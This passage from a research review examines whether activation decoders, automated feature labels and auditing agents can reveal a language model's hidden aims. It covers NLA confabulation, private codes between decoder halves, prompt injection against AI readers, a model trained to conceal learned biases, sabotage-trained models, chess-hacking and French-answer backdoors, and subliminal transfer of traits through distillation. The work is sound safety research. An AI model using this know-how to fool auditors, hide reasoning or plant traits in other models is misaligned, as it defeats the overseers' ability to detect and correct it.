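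But Llama-3-8B, the previous release, did about as well as the studied model, with 77.0 on features and 49.3 on activations. Li, Guo and colleagues think the result depends on how similar the two models' activations are. If so, the advantage comes more from familiarity with the format than from self-knowledge. Two other findings fit this explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own and each other's behaviour, a task that doesn't involve reading activations, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Barez and colleagues mention that models guessed their own sampling temperature (how random their choice of tokens is) no better than they guessed that of other models.

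A good converter between formats should then close most of the gap. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral with LatentQA's method to read Llama's activations without one, accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to zero. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds an adapter, a small network that turns each activation into a series of vectors that the outside decoder can take in like words. The adapter first learns to help the decoder recover the original text, and then the two learn to answer questions. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on a measure of similarity to the correct answers when it read Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama scored 0.379 when it read itself. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also uses an adapter, so that one model can describe another's sparse autoencoder features.

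Several of the same researchers went further. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a decoder to rewrite the original text from one activation, without telling it what anyone wants to know. A separate model then answers questions using only the rewritten text. After ordinary training, the decoder writes eight versions for each activation, and further rounds of training teach it to prefer versions that preserve more of the content. The scores below combine questions about the gist of the original text with questions about its details, where 1 would be perfect:

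| Model being read | Model that writes | After ordinary training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | A copy of itself | 0.458 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.348 | 0.409 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | A copy of itself | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.638 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.520 |

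(Qwen3-0.6B had only one round of preference training for Llama and several for Mistral.)

The outside decoders do worse at first, but with enough training a 4-billion-parameter model reads a 24-billion-parameter model slightly better than a copy of the larger model does. For comparison, an Activation Oracle built from Llama scored 0.423 on the same questions. The extra training also makes the texts repetitive. In more than a third of Qwen3-4B's final texts about Llama, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text.

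These results are encouraging, but they measure how well a decoder recovers the text that the studied model read, which the researchers chose and already have. An auditor wants to know what the model added to that text, such as a suspicion, a plan or a secret. A decoder could score very well in this table without ever reporting any of these.

This limitation matters most if the studied model is far more capable than the decoder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had some success using a larger model, Vicuna 13B, to read a smaller relative, Vicuna 7B, but safety work would need a weaker model to read a stronger one. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suspect that a decoder can describe what a model has added to its input only if the two know similar things. A weak decoder might therefore miss the ideas it couldn't have had itself, or replace them with something familiar. This argument concerns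 future models, and experiments that recover short news items and encyclopedia entries can't settle it.

An outside decoder satisfies the literal ban on sampling text from the studied model, and it doesn't inherit any habit of persuasion in that model's weights. But the content still comes from the studied model's activations. If an activation already represents the wording of a reply, a good enough decoder will write out part of that reply. The J-lens sometimes shows that activations do represent such wording.

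The most practical choice may be an earlier version of the studied model, saved before the training that raised concerns. Its activations have the same format as the studied model's, which would explain why Llama-3-8B did so well, and the oracle made from ordinary Gemma could already name some of the Taboo words. Anthropic's NLAs for its largest models usually start from early snapshots and seem to transfer between versions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they haven't studied this carefully. An earlier version may lack names for things the studied model learned later, such as a fictional Oxford study. If the dangerous tendencies arose while the model was first learning to predict text, the earlier version probably has them too, and the lab would need a decoder from an unrelated model.

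## Can text decoded from activations be believed?

Whichever model writes the explanations, researchers have to decide how much of them to believe. They can easily check some claims against the passage that the studied model was reading. If an explanation refers to a king and the passage contains no king, the explanation is wrong. But they can't use the passage to check whether the model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive someone, which are the claims auditors care about most.

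### False claims about the passage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and checked them against the passage. About 64% of the claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those about finer details such as quotations. Haiku made some mistakes, so the figures are approximate.

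The false claims were usually related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Researchers call this confabulation. Denamganaï reports a similar result for NLAs on a benchmark called WorkspaceBench. Their explanations included much of the content being tested for, such as "iron" when a model had to give the symbol of element 26. But nearly every explanation also contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

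As training went on, NLAs for three Claude models explained more of the variance and did better on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one classification test). But they made false claims at roughly the same rate throughout, and their writing got worse.

This is a little odd, because deleting a true claim from an explanation hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training ought to favour true claims. But deleting a false claim hurts more when the claim is related to the passage than when it is unrelated. The mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* probably helped the reconstructor because it points to Korean history, and whether the text cites that source doesn't affect the reconstruction. That may be why training doesn't remove such claims.

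Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They tested the second rule on the last ten tokens of each text, and repeated claims were true more often. But both rules come from claims about the passage and may not hold for claims about the model. A verbaliser that is consistently wrong about some kind of text could also repeat the same false claim at every token.

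Interpreting the explanations still takes judgement. In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method, which traces gradients through sparse autoencoder features, supported this. But the explanation at the token where the model gave its answer also referred to deception. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive, because the earlier tokens showed no sign of such a plan. That seems reasonable, but someone who already distrusted the model could have read the same text as evidence that it meant to deceive.

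### Claims about the model

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect this belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they read explanations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test.

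Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 real evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. When the researchers made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each, though several differences were within noise.

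This is decent evidence that references to testing follow something real in the model. It supports comparisons between sets of transcripts much better than it supports any single explanation. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations mentioned this suspicion. Even explanations of tokens next to these statements left it out. The tests also relied on replies sampled from the model, so an internals-only study would have to rebuild them around text written by people.

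### Looking for a hidden code

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they could develop a private code in which the wording carries information that human readers don't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the explanations before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered it more, perhaps by a growing amount late in training. But those edits also remove content, so the larger drops are weak evidence of a code.

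Denamganaï ran a similar test on the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with explanations from 60 conversations. The test scores the damage from changing an explanation on a scale from 0 (the reconstruction doesn't move) to 1 (it moves as far as it would if the text described a different activation). Rewrites by an outside model that kept the meaning typically scored 0.021, while shuffling the original words scored 0.152. So this NLA depends more on word order than on the exact words, as one would expect of ordinary English. However, about 5% of the rewrites scored above 0.25, even though a checking model had judged them to mean the same, and these could not be identified from the text.

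These results are fairly reassuring about present NLAs. But in early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training would probably lead to a hidden code if someone pushed the optimisation far enough.

The rewording tests also miss codes that depend on which claims appear rather than on how the verbaliser words them. If a verbaliser always mentioned a king when the activation represented a refusal, every paraphrase and the French translation would still mention the king. The useful false claims about Korean history are a mild and innocent version of this.

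### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Denamganaï turned this worry into a short proof. Take an NLA with verbaliser V and reconstructor R, and let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "Rome" and "Paris" wherever they occur. Build a second NLA that applies the swap after writing and undoes it before reconstructing:

V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z))

For every activation h, the second NLA then gives

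R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The two NLAs produce identical reconstructions, so they get the same score on any measure of reconstruction. But when the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum, the second NLA's explanation places the Colosseum in Paris. Anyone who believes this explanation learns something false, and no reconstruction score can rule that out.

The proof shows what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Training an NLA on English summaries first makes a complete swap of meanings unlikely, and Denamganaï grants that reconstruction and readability may well be correlated among the NLAs people actually train.

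An NLA's explanations can be implausible even when they explain most of the variance, as an experiment that Denamganaï cites shows. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the example explanations used in the warm start. The first got normal examples and the second got deliberately implausible ones. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, so a lab that tracked only this measure would have thought them nearly equal. But an AI judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and only 0.7% of the second's. Claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA hold up far more often, so these rates may not apply to large models.

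### Picking the true account

Denamganaï then directly measured what a reader can learn from the explanations. The test used just under a hundred real chat conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims each time. In one case, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one. A judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation.

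The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, counting ties as half. A careful reader can sometimes spot the edited sentences without any evidence, so the judge also did the task with an explanation from the wrong conversation. The result is

gain = (score with the right explanation − score with the wrong one) / (1 − score with the wrong one)

For Qwen the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation itself, it gained between 92% and 100%. When the false accounts described other conversations, the judge gained 73% from Qwen's explanations. So the explanations were good evidence of which conversation the model had read but poor evidence of its exact contents. This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found about themes and details.

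A private code doesn't seem to be the cause. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, but it picked the true account from Qwen's explanations as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. But Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's from Gemma's explanations, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions. This advantage reversed when the true accounts were worded differently, and Denamganaï has no explanation for that.

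Part of the problem may be the activation rather than the NLA. A linear probe used to recover the gist of the conversation from the same activation gained only 17%, so much of the detail may be missing there or hard to extract. Other decoding methods did no better. The judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle's answers about Gemma and at most 7% from the logit lens. The comparison slightly disadvantages the oracle, which received only the request "Describe this text." rather than a specific question. It also slightly favors the conversation itself, because a model reading the conversation had already removed false accounts that it couldn't tell from the true one.

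For facts stated in a conversation, nothing can beat reading the conversation. Denamganaï writes this as

I(fact; explanation) ≤ I(fact; activation) ≤ I(fact; conversation)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Facts about the model's own processing have no such ceiling, since an activation also depends on the model's weights. An NLA could therefore be worth having even if it is bad at retelling conversations.

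### A cause that the explanations left out

Denamganaï tested one fact of this kind with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)." If the model picks B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the answer. In the control case, the hint points to B, which the model would have picked anyway. The two prompts look alike, so distinguishing the cases requires a separate run without the hint.

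Just before the model answered, a linear probe on one activation could partly separate the two cases. On two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No method that relied on the explanations gained more than 8%.

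This may be the paper's most useful result for an internals-only study, because a simple probe beat hundreds of paragraphs of generated text and needed no sampling. But Denamganaï chose, from nine candidate tokens, the one where the probe worked best for Qwen, which tilts the comparison in the probe's favour. At the end of the hint, the explanations did describe the hint, but they did so whether or not it later changed the answer. The probe also needed labelled examples, so someone had to suspect hints beforehand.

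### Answers from the decoder's own memory

A decoder can also be wrong because it draws on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues' comparison with plain text had shown that a model could answer the usual test questions without seeing any activations. In a second check, they had another model try to rebuild the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text alone. Llama got 82% of the questions about currencies right, against 79% for LatentQA's method with the activations. On such questions, a decoder may be doing little more than recovering the input and then answering as any chatbot would.

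Li and colleagues tested whether a decoder's answers come from the studied model's knowledge or the decoder's own. They trained the studied model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on biographies of invented people, then asked a decoder that had never seen the biographies about these people's countries, favourite foods and other attributes. When people's countries fitted their names, the decoder trained with LatentQA's method named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them, this fell to 3%. The decoder's answers then matched the original biographies better than the shuffled ones the studied model had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names. When both the names and the facts were made up, it got nothing right on any of six attributes.

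When only the decoder had been trained on the biographies, it should have failed completely if it was faithful. It still answered correctly 45% of the time about favourite foods and 12% of the time about countries. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck explains some of this, but probably not the 45%.

The same short lists of answers make another result harder to interpret. A linear probe on the activations of a model that had learned the biographies was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Perhaps the activations held so little readable information about these people that even an excellent decoder would have done poorly.

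Decoders sometimes answer from the activations rather than from memory. The Activation Oracle made from ordinary Gemma named Taboo words that it could only have got from the activations. It may have succeeded because the Taboo words were everyday words it already knew, whereas an invented person's favourite drink was a new fact. Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, whose training at least penalises text that leads to a poor reconstruction.

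### Can an oracle tell when it is wrong?

Unreliable text would be less of a problem if it came with a trustworthy measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for such a measure using Taboo models with 20 secret words. Their four oracles, built from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, were right 17% to 65% of the time. A confidence measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

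All four oracles were useless at rating their own confidence from 0 to 100. One gave a rating of 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, and its ratings were higher on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better. In that example, the right answer came back in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in only 10%. When the oracle had to write freely, agreement between samples gave the best calibrated confidence, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the sampling.

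Agreement shows that an answer is stable, not that it is true. A decoder that always derives a country from someone's name would give the same answer every time, even when that answer was wrong.

The best method on every oracle involved no free writing at all. A program supplied each of the 20 candidate words as the answer and calculated how probable the oracle found it:

confidence in a word = p(word) / sum of p over all 20 candidates

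Using the oracle's logits to choose from a list of candidate answers, instead of letting it write freely, more than doubled the accuracy in the best case. Torrielli and colleagues think that generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the real answer when the oracle writes freely. The method also suits an internals-only study, because it needs only the oracle's logits. But somebody has to write the list, and an auditor looking for an unknown plan can't list twenty candidates. The method also always picks one of the candidates, even if all are wrong.

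The oracle's accuracy can also depend heavily on which layer it reads. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was right 41% of the time when it read activations from three-quarters of the way up the model, but only 6% from halfway up. Torrielli and colleagues could pick the better layer because they knew the secret words, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't know.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle's explanation was a made-up story about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA.

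### Fewer inventions, more gaps

The text-rewriting decoder by Zhao and colleagues was partly an attempt to reduce inventions. They tested it on material unlike its training data, including 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes and 250 harmful requests. All the decoders in the table read activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Decoder | Right name | Invented name | Age within two years | Right sex | Aim of harmful request |
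|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 54% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues, before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues, after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 77% |
| Guessing with no text at all | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 7% |

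The new decoder mostly left patients' names out, so it hardly ever invented one but almost never gave the right one either. This is an improvement for a safety audit, because a reader can notice a missing name but can't tell that a confidently stated one is false. After preference training, the decoder was the best at conveying the aim of a harmful request, but the training also reduced its accuracy on the patient's sex to chance, while every other decoder recovered it almost perfectly. The rewards rarely depended on such facts, so the training did little to preserve them.

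### Whether unreliable text is also a channel

These experiments measure accuracy, but none tests whether a model could use the decoded text to influence its readers. The Taboo models had learned not to say a particular word, but nobody had trained them to mislead a decoder. Nobody checked whether false claims in the explanations tended to make the studied model look good.

A decoding method can be unreliable without giving the studied model any influence over auditors. When an Activation Oracle makes up a patient's name, the name comes from the oracle rather than the studied model. But a perfect decoder would write out any persuasive argument that an activation contained, so better decoders would help auditors and also expose them to more influence from the model.

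A gain of only 12% isn't reassuring either, because it measures how well accounts that differ in one or two claims can be told apart. Decoded text is worst at conveying such details and best at conveying themes, such as "This model means well."

Errors in the decoded text can also do harm even if the model does nothing to cause them. Researchers who know that most details are false have to decide which claims to ignore, and they can easily ignore the ones that don't fit their expectations, as someone might have done with the references to deception in the rigged-tool case.

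Denamganaï's lineups could be adapted to look for deliberate influence. Researchers could write false accounts that flatter the model more than the true one does, and see whether the model's explanations lead a judge to pick those false accounts more often than a trusted model's explanations do. They would need a model whose real aims they already knew, probably one they had trained themselves.

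## Does it help if another AI does the reading?

A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far more than people could interpret by reading passages. Language models now do most of this reading, and some also plan and run whole investigations. This could make an internals-only study safer as well as faster. A trusted model could read the passages that the studied model's activations selected and report on them so that people don't have to read them, although the trusted model would still be exposed to them.

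### Writing and scoring labels

Many current methods for labelling features build on OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from May 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) spells out a version of the procedure for autoencoder features:

1. Run the studied model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record how active the feature is at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
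2. Take the twenty fragments with the highest activations, show GPT-4 five of them along with the numbers, and ask it to suggest when the feature is active.
3. Give this explanation to a second model, GPT-3.5, and have it predict the activation at each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the score:

score = correlation(predicted activations, actual activations)

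The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature. Just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

The labelling model writes all the text in this procedure. The studied model contributes only the activations, which determine the passages that the labelling model sees. This leaves much less room for persuasion. If a feature is most active on essays about how harmless AI is, the researcher reads a label such as "arguments that AI is safe" instead of the essays. But automation doesn't correct a biased selection of passages. If an AI gets five passages about chess, it will label the feature "chess", just as a person would.

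A high score doesn't rule out a bad label either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. Random text fragments rarely contain the word, so testing on them seldom reveals that the label is too broad.

Newer tests are harder to pass. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two unrelated open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Mistral, label features and test each other's labels. The labelling model sees up to ten of the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and five more from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The testing model then has to use the label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, including some that activate a similar feature. Other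 tests are easier. The benchmark SAEBench, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, measures how often a judge correctly predicts whether a passage activates the feature at all.

### How far to trust a label

Even a label that fits its examples can mislead someone who applies it to other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, examined labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Claude Sonnet wrote the main set. Karne chose features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. These features should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian, but they missed it up to four times as often as they missed a reworded English sentence. The labels didn't indicate this. A researcher who relied on a "deception" feature could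 therefore miss deception in a language that was less common in the studied model's training data.

People still catch errors that automatic checks miss. In *DECODE*, experts who sorted features by what had gone wrong with their explanations found failures that an automatic baseline had classified as valid. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Software that extended those judgments to other features scored between 0.23 and 0.29. So labels are useful for deciding which features to look at, but people should check the evidence themselves before drawing an important conclusion from a label.

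### An agent that audits a misaligned model

An AI agent can choose its own experiments, whereas a labelling model answers one question about material someone else has prepared. For example, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes an explanation of a feature, writes test cases meant to disprove it, and then revises it. Barez and colleagues think it should be difficult for a model to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with many tools.

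Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an agent on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases in systems that score replies, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know the earlier paper about this model. Its tools varied between versions of the test and included conversation with the target, sparse autoencoder features, NLA explanations and a search of the target's training data. To win, its report had to show that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study, rather than just list strange habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers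 had tuned until its grades agreed with their own for 22 reports. They had also added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the original rubric gave too little. This change seems fair, but it helps the agents with NLAs.

Without training data, agents with NLAs won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Training data changed the picture:

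- When agents could search all of the training data, NLAs still raised the win rate.
- When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.
- Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version.

Oddly, agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data. They tended to assume that the problem had come from later training, so when they had the later data, they mostly searched there.

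*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier Anthropic agent that uncovered a hidden goal 42% of the time using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. That agent used a different auditor model and different software, so its result isn't directly comparable with the newer one. The newer result matters more for a model whose training data is unavailable or too large to search. NLAs clearly helped there, but about six out of seven audits still failed. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

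### What the audit would lose without conversation

The agent in this audit also conversed with the target, so the audit was not an internals-only study. In a typical winning run without training data, the agent got the target to write a recipe with chocolate in it, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known bias. An internals-only agent couldn't get the recipe to run the NLA on, or ask a follow-up question. It would also need the exception for NLAs.

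The most important clue might still be available without sampling a reply, because explanations mentioned these biases most often at the token that opens the model's turn. The mentions on prompts such as the omelette request also came from this token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have chosen those nine prompts in advance. But they knew which layer to read, because earlier work had located a relevant feature just before the model's midpoint. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up often mentioned individual biases but not the systems that score replies. An agent that didn't know which layer to read would have to record several and train an NLA for each.

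Working only from internals would do more damage to the catalogue of the model's behaviours. An agent could compare the target's loss on human-written recipes with and without chocolate, but only if someone had already thought to test for chocolate.

It's unclear how much an agent gains from choosing its own prompts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to work out what individual parts of a model do. Its tools were the logit lens, activation patching and a display of which tokens each part attends to, so it never needed sampled text, but it did write new prompts after seeing results. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each part. The researchers also gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results, from ten prompts and ten randomly chosen patching experiments, and had it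 write its explanation in one go. Over six tasks from published research, the two approaches did about equally well, though neither consistently matched the human explanations.

This is encouraging for studies with fixed inputs, but it may reflect the test more than the value of follow-up experiments. Claude seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that can recall or guess the answer gains little from further experiments. With a new and dangerous model, the agent would have no published answer to recall.

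### An AI as the first reader

An AI reader with tools can do more harm than mislabeling a feature. Suppose the top examples for a feature include a web page containing an instruction for any AI reading it to run a certain command. A person would ignore the instruction, but an agent might follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. This could happen without the studied model intending it, because the web contains such pages and the feature may simply respond to commands. Even so, the model's activations could lead to actions on a lab's computers without any human reading the page.

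The simplest protection is to have one model read the text and another act on the results. The labelling model needs no tools. Researchers can give it short passages and accept only a short label in return. An agent that plans experiments can then work from the labels. The labels might still contain something harmful, but only if it remained after a different model had summarised the text.

AI readers also have an advantage over people, because researchers can repeatedly test how easily an AI reader is influenced. Researchers can insert flattering passages about the studied model into a set of examples, run a fresh copy of the reader on the examples with and without them, and compare the reports. They can repeat this a thousand times because no copy remembers earlier tests, whereas a human reader would notice what was being tested after a few rounds.

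Shared ancestry is harder to test for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess the alignment of new ones. In the NLA audit, the target, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models. A reader from the same family may have the same blind spots as the studied model. If an unwanted goal arose during early training shared by both models, the reader might have that goal too and write lenient reports. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and the result doesn't show what happens if the auditor has the same goal as its target.

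For labelling, a lab can easily avoid this problem by using an unrelated model. A reader from the same family has an advantage in interpreting raw activations, but top-activating examples are ordinary text, which an unrelated model can read just as well. Using two unrelated labelling models, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, would also make a shared blind spot less likely.

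### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Related models might also be sensitive to signals that people can't see. The best evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the preference and train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers. The student begins to prefer owls too.

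The effect can be very large. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with other preferences. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in 0.06% of its answers about politicians. When the numbers came from a copy that had been told to love Trump, the student mentioned him in 78%. Inspecting the numbers doesn't help much in detecting the preference. A classifier used to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

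More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking the software. Students trained on its predictions for number sequences tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a male name or no name. Their training data contained no names and no French.

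An experiment with a small image classifier comes closest to an internals-only study, because the teacher doesn't write anything. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra logits on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance, although they had never trained on a digit.

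The explanation lies in the shared starting point. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

step = α · Jᵀ J Δ

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

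step · Δ = α · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from what the teacher learned, whatever the inputs are. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) states the general result that a small enough step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

The result covers a single step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps still pointed slightly towards recognising digits in 78% of cases. When they removed that part of each step, the student still learned the extra logits normally, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

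### Where subliminal learning fails

Most early evidence suggested that teacher and student must start from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a student from the same base on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting score rose from 27% to 60%. Nemotron, an unrelated model, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model.

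Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a teacher's preference can transfer to a student that doesn't share its starting model, though the effect is usually weak when it passes through number sequences. They used small Pythia models and compared each student's preference for an animal with that of control students. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those that did. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

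The effect is also fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student named wolves 50% of the time when its prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but only 13% without them. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so an adapter isn't always necessary.

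### Reading the records and training on them

In all of these experiments, the student's weights change. When a model only reads the same numbers in its prompt, its weights don't change, so the argument about gradients doesn't apply. What it reads may still influence its report, but that influence doesn't carry over to a fresh copy. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor reason to forbid AI readers, even ones from the same family as the model being studied.

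The risk of passing on traits through training is a much better reason to keep the records of an internals-only study out of training data. Companies routinely train one model on another's next-token probabilities, and an internals-only study can record these without sampling any tokens. The probabilities carry traits more efficiently than text does. Dubiński and colleagues needed 50 times as much data to pass on the French backdoor with sampled tokens, and the effect was still weaker.

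In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student continued ordinary passages from the Pile and trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities for those continuations. The teacher wrote no text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Unlike the noise images in the digit experiment, which didn't depend on either network, these inputs changed as the student wrote new ones.

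Part of the signal was visible in the probabilities. Words related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among its top ten predictions more than a hundred times as often as they did among the original model's. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 tokens for animal names from the training, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but didn't stop. A lab could use the same filter only if it already knew which trait to look for.

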